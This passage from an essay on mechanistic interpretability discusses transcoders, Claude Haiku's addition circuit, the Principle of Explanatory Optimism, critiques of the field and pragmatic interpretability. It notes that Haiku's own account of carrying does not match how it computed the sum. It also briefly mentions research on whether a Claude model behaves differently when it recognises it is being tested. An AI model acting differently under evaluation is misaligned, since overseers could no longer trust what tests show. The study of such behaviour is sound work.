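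Rudin's warning about second models applies here too, since a transcoder is a second model. It imitates Haiku layer by layer, which is stricter than matching outputs. But Ameisen and colleagues accept that a transcoder could reproduce every activation in its training data and still work differently from the original, which is why the interventions on Haiku matter so much.

Haiku's explanation of its own answer meets none of these definitions as an account of how it computed the sum. The explanation is a good *justification* of the answer, and a child could learn to add from it. It would probably satisfy most listeners, but satisfaction is poor evidence that an explanation is correct. The error shows up when we ask a contrastive question, such as why the answer was 95 and not 85. According to the explanation, the carried 1 made the difference, but in Haiku the difference came from the estimate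 that put the sum near 92.

### Truth, understanding, prediction and control

People want at least four things from a mechanistic explanation: a true account of the mechanism, human understanding, predictions about new cases, and control over the model. The addition example shows that an explanation can provide some of these without the others. Haiku's weights describe its mechanism accurately but give people no understanding of it. The story about carrying is easy to understand, but Haiku doesn't add that way.

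The carrying story also leads to bad predictions. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so someone who believed the story would expect a model that can add two-digit numbers to add twenty-digit ones too. The parallel paths give a reason to doubt this, because estimating a sum to within five is much harder for long numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy on addition still collapsed on longer numbers after training had improved how it represented them. This result fits the parallel paths better than the carrying story, but it doesn't test Haiku's mechanism directly, and the model may have had trouble representing the longer numbers as well as adding them.

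An explanation can also help us control a model without accurately describing how it normally works. Feucht and colleagues could steer Llama towards a chosen month by changing the features that track the sum, but they had to make them ten times as strong as normal. They suggest that the features alone may not fully override the model's later computation. Steering at that strength shows that the features can affect the answer, but it is weaker evidence of what they do at their normal strength.

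Prediction seems to be the best test of the other three, even for people who don't value it in itself. Researchers can't compare an explanation with the mechanism directly, so they have to judge its truth by checking its predictions against experiments. We can test people's understanding by asking them to make predictions, and controlling a model requires predicting what a change will do. But predicting correctly isn't enough, because a table of all 10,000 sums would predict Haiku's correct answers perfectly without explaining how it adds.

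### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

All of this assumes that a network contains something people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the **Principle of Explanatory Optimism**. Informally, it is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms of neural networks that generalise (do well on new data). In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to how such a network behaves, and in its weak form, most of it. The conjecture is about people who have plenty of time, good explanations, and tools such as external memory. It covers only intelligences within some class of "explanatory complexity", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave others to define.

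They compare the principle to the idea that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. On this view, some minds may be universal explainers, able to understand any other mind of the same class. The comparison is suggestive, but simulating something is much easier than understanding it. A person with enough time and paper could work through Haiku's calculations by hand and still not know about the two paths.

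An **alien concept**, one that a network uses but nobody could ever translate into human terms, would count against the principle. An unfamiliar concept would not be enough. Few people have a concept for adding something near 36 to something near 60, for example, but anyone can learn it in a minute. To count against the principle, an alien concept must also matter to the network's behaviour. The weak form of the principle could survive a few such concepts.

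Researchers probably can't identify an alien concept with certainty, because when they fail to understand a pattern, they may just need more time or a better method. The 21.7% error isn't strong evidence of alien concepts, since it fell as the transcoders got larger. Stronger evidence would be a pattern that interventions show to be important, but whose effects people still can't predict after years of work with good tools. Even that would only make the principle less likely to be true.

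Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no argument that the principle is true. They think that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if the weak form is false, and that good arguments against the weak form should lead researchers to consider working on something else. The addition result slightly supports the principle, but we would expect the principle to hold for addition even if it failed elsewhere.

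### Are networks too complex?

The principle could also fail without alien concepts, if each part of a network made sense but there were too many parts. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the field has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort, because it rests on the false assumption that people can reduce a large network's behaviour to mechanisms simple enough to understand. They think this can't be done because large networks are complex systems. They wrote this shortly after Amodei predicted something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, and after Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

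Forecasters predict rain without following individual molecules, although the molecules produce the rain. Some systems may allow no such shortcut, so that the quickest way to find out what they will do is to run them. If a language model is one of these systems, a complete account of its parts would be no easier to use than the model itself.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* accepts that complexity is the central difficulty but argues that it hides regularities. The theory it proposes would mostly predict broad quantities, such as how a network's performance changes with its size, much as physicists describe the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. This answers the claim that networks are too complex for science, but such a theory would usually leave out how a particular model adds 36 and 59, so networks may still be too complex for *mechanistic* explanation.

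The addition circuit is more direct evidence against this criticism. Researchers used their knowledge of it to predict that swapping one feature would change the last digit of a date, so "failed to provide insight" is too strong. But Hendrycks and Hiscott could point out that the researchers chose the example because it worked, and that concerns about AI rarely involve two-digit addition. Researchers don't yet know whether deception or refusal has an equally compact mechanism. Williams and colleagues would add that a failure to find simple mechanisms at one level doesn't rule them out at another.

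### Judging methods by their use

Some of the field's leading researchers have also become less ambitious. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said in a 2025 interview with Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead. Later that year, the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes its move away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses problems directly relevant to the safety of advanced AI, and measures progress on **proxy tasks**, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. It tries simple methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and designs new ones only if those fail.

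In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave an example from Anthropic, where researchers wanted to study whether a Claude model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Adding a pattern to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

This is close to Krishnan's argument that researchers should pursue their ends directly instead of pursuing interpretability. It has the same weakness, since a team can only measure progress on problems it has thought of. But a proxy task can reveal that a method doesn't work, whereas researchers who judge their own explanations can easily believe they understand more than they do.

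*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that understanding and intervention are separate goals, and that the one with a metric "eats the other". Its example is tools that turn a model's activations into written descriptions. These tools can describe thoughts that the model doesn't have, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description. The post argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric. That choice seems too stark, because a team could use a proxy task to test an explanation, but the post is right that a method can score well without providing one.

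*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six orientations with different goals and trade-offs. It also lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks for safety. Both approaches face this risk, since people can trust a tool too much because it scores well or because it offers a convincing explanation.

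### Is usefulness evidence of truth?

An explanation's usefulness is evidence that it is true only if a false explanation would have been less useful. Suppose someone wrongly believes that network B works like network A, and wants to double its output. They double every weight that leads into the output, and the output doubles. This success is no evidence that they are right about the mechanism, because the same change works in both networks. If they had halved only the ReLU(x) unit's outgoing weight, the result would have shown their mistake.

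Feucht and colleagues' experiment with months was informative for the same reason. If Llama had counted around a circle of 12, copying its activations into a sum should have produced 2, because February is the second month. It produced 14, as they had predicted.

Most practical successes don't separate rival explanations this clearly. A detector for harmful requests can score well because it responds to what makes a request harmful, or because it responds to words that are common in such requests. An engineer who only needs to filter requests like the ones in the test can reasonably stop at the score, because the aim is a useful detector rather than an explanation of how it works. If the detector also has to work on untested requests, such as rephrased ones, it matters which explanation is correct. The engineer can find out by testing the detector on harmful requests that avoid those words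 and harmless ones that contain them.
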